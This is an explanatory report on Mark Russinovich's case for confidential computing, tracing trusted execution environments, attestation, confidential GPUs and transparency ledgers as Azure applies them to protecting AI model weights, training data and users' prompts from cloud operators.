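# Mark Russinovich on confidential computing for protecting AI models and data

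## The case for protecting data while it is processed, 2015 to 2023

Confidential computing protects data while a computer works on it. A program processes the data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical server among many virtual machines). Before anyone hands over a secret, the hardware supplies signed evidence of what is running inside the TEE. A customer can then rent a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider's staff or software read the data. That data may be a patient's record, a question to a chatbot, or the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model.

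Mark Russinovich is one of the most prominent advocates of confidential computing. He spoke at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) as chief technology officer, deputy chief information security officer and Technical Fellow of Microsoft Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. He joined Microsoft in 2006, when it bought Winternals Software, which he had co-founded. Microsoft sells confidential computing, so his employer has a commercial interest in the case he makes for it.

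Russinovich starts from a gap in ordinary encryption. Cloud providers encrypt data at rest, on disks, and in transit, on the network. They do not normally encrypt data in use, while it is in memory and being computed on, because a processor needs the readable version to work on it. In *VC3*, a 2015 paper Russinovich co-authored, Schuster, Costa and colleagues worried most about a single malicious insider with administrator privileges, and then about outsiders who exploit a flaw in the operating system or hypervisor.

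Fully homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it. But Schuster and colleagues judged that this and related techniques would slow general-purpose computation spread over many machines by orders of magnitude. A TEE decrypts the data and computes at close to normal speed, but the customer has to trust the chip.

### From an unknown server to a released key

The processor blocks other software from reading or changing a TEE's memory, and many designs also encrypt data that leaves the chip. But a remote customer can't rely on isolation alone, because a dishonest operator could write a program that imitates a TEE. In *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, Russinovich, Costa and colleagues (2021) therefore require a hardware root of trust, a secret unique to each device. The device can record this secret in fuses on the chip at the end of manufacturing. The manufacturer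 collects the matching public key and issues a certificate for it, so that others can verify that a signature came from a genuine device.

The hardware can use keys derived from that secret to sign an attestation, which is a report of the code and configuration the TEE is running. The report contains measurements, such as a hash of the TEE's initial memory, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes. If the hash matches the one the customer expects, she opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.

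Her stored data is still encrypted. A key release policy allows a decryption key to be released only to a TEE whose attestation matches stated values. On Azure, the new TEE sends its report to an attestation service, which checks it against the customer's uploaded policy and issues a token. The TEE presents the token to a hardware security module, a hardened device that stores keys, and receives the key. Policies can be narrow: Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a task that must run in a particular version of Intel's technology, in the German Azure data center, with certificates valid that day. The customer sets this up once, and the service can then authorize thousands of machines. Because the cloud provider operates the attestation service, the service must itself run in TEEs. Otherwise, the customer would have to trust the provider again.

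The hardware and software that must still work correctly for the protection to hold make up the trusted computing base (TCB). Attestation identifies the software in the TCB but cannot show that it is free of malicious code or bugs. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which later led Microsoft researchers to propose public logs of deployed code.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

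The size of the trusted computing base (TCB) depends on where the hardware's isolation boundary lies. With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the boundary is inside a single program. The programmer places sensitive code and data in an isolated region of memory called an enclave, while the rest of the program, the operating system and the hypervisor stay outside. This keeps the TCB small, but the programmer has to split the application in two. SGX also lacks features that a full operating system relies on, such as multiple address spaces, so running a whole virtual machine in an enclave is awkward.

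AMD protected whole virtual machines instead. In a confidential VM, the hardware shields the virtual machine's memory and processor state from the provider's hypervisor. AMD (2020) describes how the company developed this protection in stages. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), introduced in 2016, encrypted each machine's memory under its own key, and a 2017 extension encrypted the processor's registers whenever control passed to the hypervisor. Both designs assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. A malicious hypervisor could still do damage without reading any data, for instance by replacing a piece of encrypted memory with an older copy.

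SEV-SNP, the third version, is designed on the assumption that the hypervisor is malicious. It keeps a table that records the owner of each four-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines may use, and the hardware lets only the owner write to that page. A virtual machine that reads its own private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), places an Intel-signed software module between the hypervisor and the confidential VM. Intel explains that the module controls changes to the VM's private memory mappings and clears the registers before the hypervisor regains control. TDX still uses an SGX enclave, but only to sign the attestation.

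| | Intel SGX | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected unit | Part of one program | Whole virtual machine | Whole virtual machine |
| Chip maker's share of the TCB | Processor and the enclave that signs attestations | Main chip, its secure processor and firmware | Processor, TDX module, other Intel-signed code, signing enclave |
| Customer's share of the TCB | Code inside the enclave | Everything in the virtual machine, including its operating system | Everything in the virtual machine, including its operating system |
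| Outside the TCB | Operating system, hypervisor, rest of the program | Hypervisor, BIOS, device drivers, external devices, other machines | Hypervisor, host operating system, BIOS, devices, platform administrator |

Confidential VMs run existing applications unmodified, which makes them much easier to adopt. However, their TCB includes many system services, and an administrator of the virtual machine can still read and write everything inside it. Neither kind of TEE guarantees that the provider will keep a workload running, and all three exclude some side channels or physical attacks from their guarantees.

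### From a prototype to an industry consortium

Microsoft researchers were working on enclaves well before Azure customers could rent them. Schuster, Costa and colleagues (2014) first described VC3 in a technical report, and the 2015 paper developed it. The system runs MapReduce jobs, in which many machines each process a slice of a large data set and others combine the results. The researchers assumed an attacker who controls all of the provider's software and hardware except the processors.

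A VC3 user encrypts her analysis code and uploads it with a small public program that handles keys. On each machine, the public program starts in an SGX enclave, creates a key, and encrypts it so that only the user can read it. The processor's signing enclave then signs the encrypted key along with the enclave's fingerprint. The user checks the signature herself, a step Azure's attestation service later automated, and sends back the keys for her code and data.

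VC3 also requires a second signature, from an enclave that the cloud provider sets up when it installs the machine. Without this signature, an attacker could buy an SGX processor, spend months extracting its secret in a laboratory, and pose as a machine in the data center. A cheating provider might also drop some of the data, so the machines produce summaries of their work that let the user check that every slice was counted once.

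Schuster and colleagues reported a negligible average slowdown for the basic protection, and 4.5% to 8% with extra checks against memory errors in the user's own code. These figures are estimates, because the team ran seven applications on its own SGX emulator and could not accurately model the slowdown from memory encryption, though measured memory traffic suggested that it would be small. The team also left traffic analysis out of scope. In a vote count between two candidates, for example, an observer who counts messages between machines could learn how the vote split, though not who won.

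In September 2017 Russinovich announced a commercial service in Microsoft's *Introducing Azure confidential computing*. He named three threats: malicious insiders with administrative or physical access, hackers who exploit bugs, and third parties who access data without the customer's consent. MSSP Alert reported that Microsoft would therefore be unable to turn over protected data in response to government warrants and subpoenas.

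That depended on which TEE the customer picked. One of the two on offer, Virtual Secure Mode, was software that relied on Microsoft's hypervisor, so it left Microsoft in the TCB. Russinovich pointed customers who wanted to exclude Microsoft altogether to SGX. He also asserted in his post, without citing figures, that most data breaches involve access to data in use. The product was still in preview when Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Lines Up Support for Azure Confidential Computing* (2018) reported on it the following May.

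The next obstacle was that each chip maker's TEE had its own development tools, and code written for one would not run on another. In August 2019 the Linux Foundation announced a Confidential Computing Consortium to work on common tools. Mackie (2019), in *Microsoft, Tech Leaders Back Confidential Computing Consortium*, listed Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, IBM and Intel among the first participants. Russinovich, in *Microsoft joins partners and the Linux Foundation to create Confidential Computing Consortium*, described data in use as the "third leg of the stool", alongside stored data and data in transit. He already included proprietary machine learning models among the things to protect. Microsoft contributed its Open Enclave toolkit, meant to let developers write enclave code once for several kinds of hardware.

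### Why a promise is not enough

The 2021 paper is the fullest statement of the argument. Russinovich and colleagues grant that large clouds, with their specialist staff and tight physical controls, are often more secure than a company's own server room. Some customers still want protection from the cloud itself because they worry about other tenants on the same hardware, software bugs, or insiders such as data center technicians. Others doubt that the provider will keep to its own stated policies, or fear subpoenas in the countries where it operates. A contract does little against most of these risks, because it cannot stop a technician from copying memory and a court order may override it.

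The paper therefore calls for "technical enforcement, rather than just business policies", so that the provider cannot read the data regardless of what it has promised or who pressures it. It also calls for small trusted computing bases (TCBs) and openness about the risks that remain.

By that standard, encryption alone is not enough. The paper calls encrypting a virtual machine "largely security theater" unless the customer has a trustworthy way of attesting its contents. If the provider supplies the machine's initial software and nobody checks it, the provider can include a program that copies out every secret the machine later decrypts, and the memory encryption will protect that program too. AMD's engineers plan for the same attack. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) lists a maliciously altered initial image among the things an untrusted cloud provider could launch. To judge a service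 that uses encrypted memory, a buyer therefore needs to know who checks the attestation and what they check it against.

### A diagnosis service that can see neither the model nor the patient

In the paper's AI example, a specialist firm supplies a diagnostic model that it does not want anyone to steal. A second company uses the model to offer diagnoses to its own customers, who do not want the company to see their medical records. All of it runs on a cloud provider's machines. Russinovich and colleagues say the company can neither steal or misuse the model nor access the medical information. Their general scheme for key release would produce this result.

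1. The supplier encrypts the model and places the model key in a hardware security module. Its policy releases the key only to a TEE that is running the agreed diagnosis program on a genuine, up-to-date processor.
2. The company starts the program in a TEE. The hardware measures the program and signs the attestation.
3. The attestation service checks the report against the supplier's policy and issues a token. The TEE exchanges the token for the model key and decrypts the model inside its protected memory.
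4. The patient's software, or a service it trusts, checks the attestation of the same TEE. Only then does it send the record over an encrypted channel, or release the key to a record already in encrypted storage.
5. The TEE runs the model and encrypts the diagnosis for the patient.

The company never holds either key. If one of its engineers changes the program to save a copy of the model, the program's fingerprint changes, so the model key is not released.

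Two weaknesses remain. Someone must have read the diagnosis program and found that it does not leak, because accurate attestation of a leaky program gives no protection. Enough of the program's answers may also reveal something about the model or the records behind it. The suggested remedy is for the enclave to limit the number of queries and add noise to the results, which makes them somewhat less accurate.

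Training can work the same way. *The Rise of Confidential Computing* (Russinovich, 2018), a set of slides for a Microsoft research meeting, shows three health facilities that encrypt their patient data under separate keys and release all three keys to one enclave, which trains a shared model. No facility sees another's records, and neither does the cloud provider. The 2021 paper adds that the finished model can leave the training enclave encrypted, with a policy that unlocks it only in another approved enclave. Large models also need graphics processors, which did not yet offer this protection commercially.

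### Forecasts

Russinovich has predicted for years that confidential computing will become routine. In May 2018, he wrote on Microsoft's Azure blog that he expected it to become "the new norm for all data processing" as it matured. The 2021 paper described the field as in its infancy but forecast that it would become as ubiquitous as TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. That comparison slightly understates the work involved, because a website can adopt TLS with a software update, whereas confidential computing needs new processors, reworked hypervisors and release policies. The paper also acknowledges that some services may never run in a fully confidential mode.

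By 2023 Russinovich was making bolder predictions. Virtualization Review (2023) quoted him as expecting that people would want data in use encrypted "regardless of how sensitive it might be". Later that year, in *Confidential Computing*, his introduction to a series of articles on the subject, he predicted that "In 10 years, 'confidential computing' will just be 'computing.'" According to one of the articles, AMD's SEV-SNP was already in service at Azure, Amazon's AWS and Google Cloud.

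## Extending the protection to NVIDIA GPUs, 2022 to 2026

A confidential VM protects data in the processor and in the VM's memory. But large AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. To answer a prompt, the VM must send the model's weights and the prompt to a GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. AMD's and Intel's designs leave external devices outside the trusted computing base (TCB), so the data loses its protection on the way.

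A GPU cannot read the VM's encrypted memory, so the GPU driver, the software in the VM that controls the device, has to place the data in ordinary memory that it and the GPU can both reach. The hypervisor can reach that memory too. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that an untrusted hypervisor can read the data passing between the processor and the GPU unless the GPU has its own confidential mode. Without that mode, an owner who had encrypted a model on disk and in the VM would still expose it every time the VM loaded it onto the GPU.

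*Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud*, from Microsoft's research division, explains that even with encrypted transfers, a dishonest host could assign the VM a GPU with malicious firmware or no protection at all, or try to read the GPU's memory directly. The designers could not lock the host out completely, because Azure needs some control over the GPU to manage it.

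### The A100 preview

Microsoft's first attempt used the NVIDIA A100. In 2022 Microsoft invited customers to a private preview of VMs with up to four of these GPUs and a new feature called Ampere Protected Memory. When an A100 starts in confidential mode, it sets aside a region of its memory and blocks the host and other GPUs from reading it. The driver requests an attestation from the GPU, checks that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product running known firmware, and then establishes a fresh encryption key with a security microcontroller on the GPU.

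From then on, the driver encrypts everything it sends. The microcontroller decrypts the data and copies it into the protected region, where the GPU computes on it unencrypted. Microsoft's researchers said this protected confidentiality. They expected NVIDIA's next generation, Hopper, to protect integrity as well, preventing attackers from tampering with the data or the model.

### How the H100 protects a computation

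Azure adopted the H100, a Hopper chip. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) announced confidential VMs with H100s on 15 November 2023. The VMs pair each GPU with an AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP, and they became generally available on 24 September 2024.

Two Microsoft sources describe the design: antdl's *Unlocking the potential of Privacy-Preserving AI with Azure Confidential Computing* (2023) and the slides Cédric Fournet of Azure Research prepared for a Zurich workshop (2024). The protection works in five steps.

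1. NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique device key during manufacturing.
2. When the GPU starts, two microcontrollers measure its firmware and configuration. They can report these measurements in a signed attestation.
3. The GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region. Hardware firewalls stop the processor and other GPUs from reaching into it. The GPU's compute engines cannot write outside the region, and its copying engines can do so only with encryption switched on. The GPU also disables its performance counters, which could leak hints about the computation.
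4. The driver, running inside the confidential VM, checks the GPU's attestation. If the GPU passes, the two set up an encrypted channel.
5. To send weights or a prompt, the driver encrypts them and copies the result into a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that the GPU can read. The GPU fetches the data over PCIe and decrypts it into the protected region. The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU too.

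A remote customer needs evidence about the VM and the GPU together, because a valid report from each would not show that the two are connected. According to Fournet's slides, Azure links them by having the GPU's report include a random number combined with a fingerprint of the VM's report. The VM then records the GPU's report among its measurements.

AMD's processors encrypt a confidential VM's data before it reaches the memory chips, but the H100 does not encrypt the data in its high-bandwidth memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Instead, the firewalls control access to that memory, which lets the GPU work at full speed. They stop other software and devices, but an attacker who could physically tap the memory inside the GPU package would find unencrypted weights and prompts. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, describes the H100's memory as encrypted, but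 Microsoft's descriptions of the design mention only firewalls. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that NVIDIA's later B100 adds memory encryption, although no cloud provider offered that chip in confidential mode when the paper appeared.

### Weights, prompts and training data

Russinovich demonstrated the H100 machines in a video. Its description, *Azure confidential VMs with NVIDIA H100 GPUs for secure retrieval augmented generation*, lists three things to protect, even from Azure's operators: the model, its training data, and users' prompts and responses. Each has a different owner, who wants to keep different people out. Russinovich had also set out the main uses in a November 2023 Microsoft post, which Redmond Magazine covered in *Azure Confidential AI* (2023).

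The owner of the weights worries about the cloud provider and whoever runs the service. As in the 2021 paper's diagnosis service, the owner can release the model's key only to a TEE running an agreed program. Antdl proposes using a publicly available inference server, such as NVIDIA's Triton, to load the model and answer requests. Because the program is public, the hospitals that send it patients' records can examine it too. After the VM decrypts and loads the weights, the confidential GPU prevents the operator from accessing them.

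Users want to hide their prompts even from the company that made the model. Russinovich uses the term "confidential inferencing" for protecting the model while also shielding requests and responses "from the model developer, service operations and the cloud provider".

Fournet's slides include a sample application that does this with Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters (weights). An extension in the user's web browser checks the reports from the VM and the GPU against a policy and encrypts the prompt. A small program inside the confidential VM decrypts it. The application can also look up passages in the user's files and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The database of passages is in the same VM, so the operator cannot read the files either.

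Training data often belongs to several organizations, like the three health facilities in Russinovich's 2018 slides. In his 2023 post, he uses the term "confidential multi-party computation" for organizations training or running a model together, with policies that control who receives the results. A related use, confidential training, keeps the model's weights inside TEEs during training. It also protects checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and gradient updates, which are the corrections that machines exchange as they train it.

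Gradient updates need protection because they can reveal a lot about the training data. This is a weakness of federated learning, an older method in which each organization trains on its own data and sends only its updates to a central server. Cryptographic methods avoid the need to trust that server, but according to antdl they are too slow for anything beyond relatively simple tasks. With confidential GPUs, the participants agree on the training code and use attestation to check that the TEE is running it, so nobody outside the TEE sees the updates.

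A TEE will still train on bad data if a participant supplies it. Antdl suggests that participants commit in advance to the data they will use, so that others can hold them accountable. This may discourage deliberate corruption of the model but does not prevent it.

### The cost in speed

The H100 slows down mainly when it communicates with the CPU. The driver has to encrypt and copy each transfer, and starting each calculation on the GPU takes slightly longer. Once the data is in the protected region, the GPU computes at full speed.

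Hande (2024), in *General Availability*, reports Microsoft's own benchmark of the Azure machines, which ran a range of models on one GPU. The overhead was negligible for most models and higher for small ones. Hande suggests giving the GPU more to do at once, with longer prompts or larger batches of requests processed together.

Invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose that confidential mode adds a fixed 2 milliseconds to every step:

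| Invented example | Computing time | Added delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one prompt | 10 ms | 2 ms | 20% |
| Small model, batch of 16 prompts | 40 ms | 2 ms | 5% |
| Large model, batch of 16 prompts | 200 ms | 2 ms | 1% |

The delay is the same in each row, but it makes up a smaller share of a longer step.

*OpenPcc* shows a similar pattern in real measurements. The researchers attached one H100 to a confidential VM on an Intel processor and ran Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a fairly small model. They compared this with a similar service with both chips' protections turned off, across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. The median wait for the first token (a word or piece of a word) rose by 6.73%. In the worst case, a single prompt of 32 tokens, it rose by 28.9%. After the first token, the median slowdown was 3.78%.

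The delay added by protection is not quite fixed. In the fastest combination, the first token took 35.6 milliseconds with protection and 31.1 without, a difference of about 5 milliseconds. In the slowest, it took 2,722 milliseconds with protection and 2,700 without, a difference of 22. The total time grew more than seventyfold between the two.

Attestation is slower, taking about two seconds, but one check can cover many requests. It adds about 22 milliseconds per request when spread over 100 requests, and less than 4 milliseconds when spread over 1,000.

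These results come from one small model on one GPU, and the researchers were testing their own system. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. The *OpenPcc* measurements are close to that for long answers but well below it for brief exchanges. The slowdown is still tiny compared with that of fully homomorphic encryption. *OpenPcc* cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, whereas its own setup produced 88 for a single user.

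Newer hardware may remove the copying step. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* described a demonstration in which a confidential VM accepted an attested device into its trust boundary and stopped copying data through bounce buffers. The device handled network traffic, so the demonstration does not show how much time this would save with a GPU.

### From one GPU to a rack

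Each of the Azure VMs released in 2024 has a single GPU. Hande recommends them for small and medium-sized models, such as the speech recognition model Whisper, the image generator Stable Diffusion and Llama 2. Dark Reading's *NVIDIA GPU-Enabled Confidential Computing on Microsoft Azure* (2024), which summarizes an interview with Russinovich and NVIDIA's Daniel Rohrer, lists pharmaceutical, financial and insurance firms among the early users. Some of these users were moving protected data to a public cloud for the first time.

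The largest models do not fit on one GPU. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 200 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter, and the H100 in the *OpenPcc* tests had 80. Operators therefore split a large model across several GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 does not protect this connection, so confidential GPUs must encrypt their data and send it through the host, which is slower.

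NVIDIA later added a mode that places eight H100s or H200s, and the four switches that connect them, inside one confidential VM. The attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, but the mode leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted to gain speed, so someone who could tap the links inside the server could read it.

Azure was slow to offer its customers anything larger. The slides for Russinovich's June 2026 keynote, *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, list the H100 VMs as Azure's only confidential GPU product. That November, Vikas Bhatia of Microsoft announced in *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) a technology preview on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. NVIDIA describes the entire rack as one confidential domain, with encrypted links between its chips, including NVLink.

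Bhatia describes a planned Microsoft demonstration on one node, which is much smaller than a rack, with four GPUs and a model of 397 billion parameters. The node first collects signed measurements of its firmware, the customer's operating system kernel and each GPU. A verifier checks the signatures, compares the GPU measurements with NVIDIA's known good values and confirms that all four GPUs are in confidential mode. The node then loads one part of the model onto each GPU and answers a request.

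The preview also changes whom the customer has to trust. In the H100 product, the customer's VM runs on Microsoft's hypervisor and host operating system, and the hardware keeps both out of the TCB. The Vera Rubin preview offers "bare-metal" machines, which customers rent without the provider's virtualization layer. The customer supplies the host operating system, which is inside the TCB, while Microsoft, as the infrastructure operator, remains outside it. A special start-up procedure also keeps the machine's UEFI boot firmware out of the TCB.

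This gives the customer more control but also more to secure. A flaw in the customer's host operating system could expose the weights and every prompt on the machine. If the customer is an AI company serving the public, its administrators may also be able to read users' data. Bhatia acknowledges that confidential hardware alone does not stop them, and that a company that wants to lock out its own staff has to design the whole service to do so.

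The verifier in the demonstration runs locally, but a hospital or model owner elsewhere would need a check it could trust remotely before releasing a key. Bhatia calls the preview a first step toward future products, and Salvator (2026), in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*, describes confidential computing for whole racks as work the two companies are still doing.

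## Protecting prompts in a hosted AI service, 2023 to 2026

A customer who rents a confidential VM chooses the program that runs in it. Most AI users instead send prompts to a model that another company hosts, and that company can change the program that handles them at any time. A user can use attestation to check which program is running, but not whether it saves a copy of her prompt.

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, a 2023 paper by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet, Russinovich and four of their Microsoft colleagues, took up this problem. It first considers a user who trusts nobody. She could download the source code and build tools, review everything, compile the program and compare its fingerprint with the attested one. The fingerprints may differ even if nobody has cheated, because compiling the same source twice does not always produce an identical program. Reviewers can also miss critical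 flaws, some of which researchers find only many years after the code's release. Cloud services often change every week, and a provider that has just learned of a serious flaw cannot wait for every user to review the fix.

### A public record of deployed code

The paper proposes a transparency ledger, an append-only public record of the code and policies that a service has deployed. A software provider can still release an update quickly, but must first record it in the ledger. Users check only that the entry exists. Auditors can examine the code later, and because all users rely on the same ledger, a few auditors can serve everyone.

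An update to an AI chat service would go through these steps:

1. The company that runs the service reviews the update and signs a statement endorsing the new program's fingerprint.
2. The ledger service checks the statement against its rules, records it and returns a receipt.
3. The company sends the program, the statement and the receipt to the cloud provider, which starts a TEE running the program.
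4. The user's software connects to the TEE. Before it sends anything private, it checks that the attestation and the signed statement contain the same fingerprint and that the receipt is valid.

The receipts rely on a Merkle tree, which combines many fingerprints, or hashes, into one. In a ledger with four entries, A, B, C and D, the ledger service hashes each entry. It then hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into a single root, which it signs. A receipt for C contains the signed root, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The user's software can then recompute the root itself from C, and if anyone has altered C, the result will not match the signed root. Receipts stay short as the ledger grows, with only about 20 hashes per receipt for a million entries.

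A dishonest cloud provider might run an old version of the program that has a known flaw but still has a genuine receipt. The ledger service can therefore issue fresh receipts confirming that no newer entry has replaced the one for that version. If the provider fetches a fresh receipt every day, users who check it will be relying on a version that is at most a day out of date.

### Accountability after the fact

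Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues illustrate the ledger's value with an example in which a local authority forces the company to eavesdrop on a single user. The company writes a version of the service that forwards her messages to a third party, signs it as a security update, and directs her requests to a TEE running it. The attestation is accurate and the replies look normal, so she has little chance of noticing. With a ledger, the company has to register the malicious version before her software will accept it. An auditor may then find it there, signed by the company.

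By then, the third party may already have her messages. The ledger service can block some bad updates in advance, for example by rejecting a program that uses an unauthorized version of a software library, but it cannot recognize a well-disguised backdoor. According to the paper, later audits "detect and deter (but not prevent)" the more sophisticated attacks.

Deterrence works only if someone examines the entries. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) uses Certificate Transparency as its model. That system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites has recorded more than 10 billion certificates, and some companies that issued certificates improperly have lost their trusted status. Programs are harder to audit than certificates. A website's owner can quickly spot a certificate she never requested, but finding a backdoor in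 an AI service takes a skilled reviewer. The paper cites serious vulnerabilities in open-source software as evidence that transparency does not ensure security, although public scrutiny can lead to faster repairs.

Users also have to trust the ledger service to some extent. Microsoft's prototype runs in SGX enclaves and lets a consortium vote on changes to its rules. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can replay its entries and detect a false receipt. With the prototype, the cloud provider can still cut off access to the ledger, so its designers suggest keeping copies elsewhere. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, as the prototype could register 1,550 statements per second.

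Microsoft has since turned the idea into a product called Signing Transparency. In announcing the preview, Microsoft emphasized the threat of stolen signing keys. A thief can use a stolen key to put a valid signature on malicious software, but must then either leave the signature out of the ledger, so that it has no receipt, or leave permanent evidence there. The security firm IOActive reviewed the service between April and June 2025. Its *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft’s Signing Transparency* (2025) reports one medium-risk issue, resolved during the review, and notes that some assurances depend on the hardware and on users.

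### The path of one audio file

In September 2024, Microsoft announced a preview of confidential inferencing for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Russinovich explained the design in *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (2024).

The designers encrypt each request separately with Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a standard protocol that lets intermediaries forward a message without being able to read it. Giving each user a direct TLS connection to the TEE would be simplest, but a large service needs load balancers to spread requests over many machines, and these normally decrypt the TLS connection to decide where each request should go. Cohere, another AI developer, also combines OHTTP with attestation.

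Here is what happens when a hospital sends in a recording of a consultation:

1. The hospital's software asks a key service for the current public key. The reply includes attestation evidence that the key service generated the key securely, and ledger receipts that tie the key to the current key release policy. The software checks this evidence before it sends anything.
2. The software seals the recording with the public key. All users have the same public key, but the software adds fresh random material each time, so identical recordings look different once sealed.
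3. The sealed recording passes through Azure's load balancers, which authenticate the customer and choose an available confidential GPU VM. They can see who sent the request, but the recording is unreadable to them.
4. A gateway program inside the VM receives the request. If it does not yet have the private key, it gets a token from Azure's attestation service and presents it to the key service. It also has to supply receipts showing that the VM's disk image and container policy are in the ledger. If the token matches the key release policy, the key service encrypts the private key so that only this VM can open it, and sends it.
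5. The gateway decrypts the recording inside the TEE and passes it to Whisper, which transcribes it on the protected GPU.
6. The gateway encrypts the transcript and returns it to the hospital's software, which decrypts it. The service discards the recording.

The hospital's network address is still visible to the load balancers. A customer who wants to hide it can send requests through a relay outside Azure. A company can also run such a relay for its staff and attach only a company-wide credential to each request, which lets Microsoft bill the company without learning which employee made the request.

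Outsiders can inspect some of the code that handles the recording because Microsoft has published the gateway's source in *Attested OHTTP Server*, along with a sample Whisper program for testing the gateway.

### The same file with one altered block

Suppose an attacker inside Microsoft changes one block, a small piece of the VM's disk image. The block is part of the software that runs the VM's containers (packaged programs such as Whisper), and the change makes that software copy every decrypted recording.

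The disk image comes with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes computed over all the blocks of its main partition, so changing any block changes the root hash. When the VM starts, it records the root hash in a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that stores a computer's start-up measurements.

If the attacker recomputes the tree to fit the altered block, the VM records a different root. The VM can still start, and a load balancer could send it the hospital's sealed recording. But in step 4, the attestation token contains the new root while the key release policy requires the old one, so the key service does not release the private key and the VM cannot open the recording.

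If the attacker instead left the original tree in place, the root would match and the key service would release the key. But the VM checks each block it reads from the partition against the tree, so it would detect the altered block.

A similar check covers the containers. Azure manages them with Kubernetes, whose administrators could otherwise start their own containers inside the VM. A policy lists the permitted containers and their settings. The VM's measurements include this policy, and software inside the VM rejects any command the policy does not allow.

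An insider who can change the key release policy has a better way to get the hospital's recordings. Administrators need this power to repair flaws quickly. If one of them got the altered image past the ledger's registration rules and approved its root, the key service would release the key, and the hospital's software would find valid receipts. Both changes would remain on record. Russinovich's statement that Microsoft "cannot target specific customers with bad code without being caught" is true only if auditors read the ledger and recognize the bad code. They may do so after the recordings have leaked.

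### What the design leaves exposed

Russinovich acknowledges in his post that some information has to leave the TEE. The billing system needs the size of each output, but not its content. The size of a transcript indicates roughly how much the speakers said. Other systems check whether the service is still running.

The service also keeps some data in caches for speed. These include the processor's cache and the attention cache, which stores a language model's intermediate results so that the model does not have to recompute them. Cached data can create side channels if, for example, one user's request changes how quickly the service answers another's. Russinovich said that the code responsible was attested and open to independent review, and that Microsoft was still researching the risks.

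Microsoft aims to let auditors see the source code, but Russinovich notes that some OpenAI models use proprietary inference code. For these models, an auditor would find the program's fingerprint in the ledger but could not read its source. Microsoft would rely instead on the sandbox around the program. The program's network traffic has to go through the gateway, which allows outbound connections only to other attested services. The program also cannot write to the disk, although some models use temporary space in memory. An auditor can verify these restrictions without knowing what the program does. They are evidence that it has few ways to leak a recording, which is weaker than evidence that it contains no code to leak one.

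Azure's confidential VMs also start in a layer of Microsoft firmware. *Transparency has value*, deeglaze's response to the 2023 paper, argues that cloud providers must either publish the source of such firmware or let customers supply their own. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system that the Stanford group built on rented Azure confidential H100 machines, not on the Whisper service. It concedes that the demonstration "actually requires trust in Azure", because the machines ran closed-source VM code. Russinovich's post refers readers to OpenHCL, Microsoft's open-source project for this firmware layer, but published source helps an auditor only if she can match it to the running firmware.

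The Signing Transparency ledger does not yet fill these gaps. Microsoft's documentation describes it as generally available but limits it to four services: Azure's attestation service, its managed hardware security module, its confidential ledger and Signing Transparency. An auditor can therefore use it to check the attestation service that confidential inferencing relies on, but not confidential inferencing itself.

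The protection also slows the service. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* warned customers to expect more delay than with ordinary Whisper, but didn't say how much.

### Four levels of guarantee

By 2025, Russinovich was sorting confidential services into three levels, which Microsoft's *Interview with Mark Russinovich* (2025) calls "on, in, and transparent". In his keynote on 23 June 2026, he added a fourth, confidential tenancy. The slides arrange the levels from the easiest to adopt to the most protective. Each one addresses a problem that the level before it leaves open, as the hospital's recording illustrates:

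| Level | What could go wrong with the recording | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| On confidential computing | Someone who controls the host machine reads it from memory | Move the existing application into a TEE |
| In confidential computing | The application saves the transcript in an ordinary database | Redesign the application so that data never leaves the protected boundary |
| Transparent confidential computing | The provider deploys an update that copies recordings | Record all code in a ledger that outsiders can audit |
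| Confidential tenancy | An attacker exploits a flaw in the approved program and sends recordings elsewhere | Restrict where the service can send data |

Microsoft uses some of its own services as examples of the "in" level. One in Russinovich's slides is the service that syncs passkeys, which replace passwords, for Microsoft's Edge browser. The service runs in confidential containers, keeps its keys in a managed hardware security module and stores users' recovery data in a confidential ledger. Converge Digest's *Inside the Confidential Computing Summit* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also moved payment processing, Windows and Xbox licensing, and login token signing into confidential computing.

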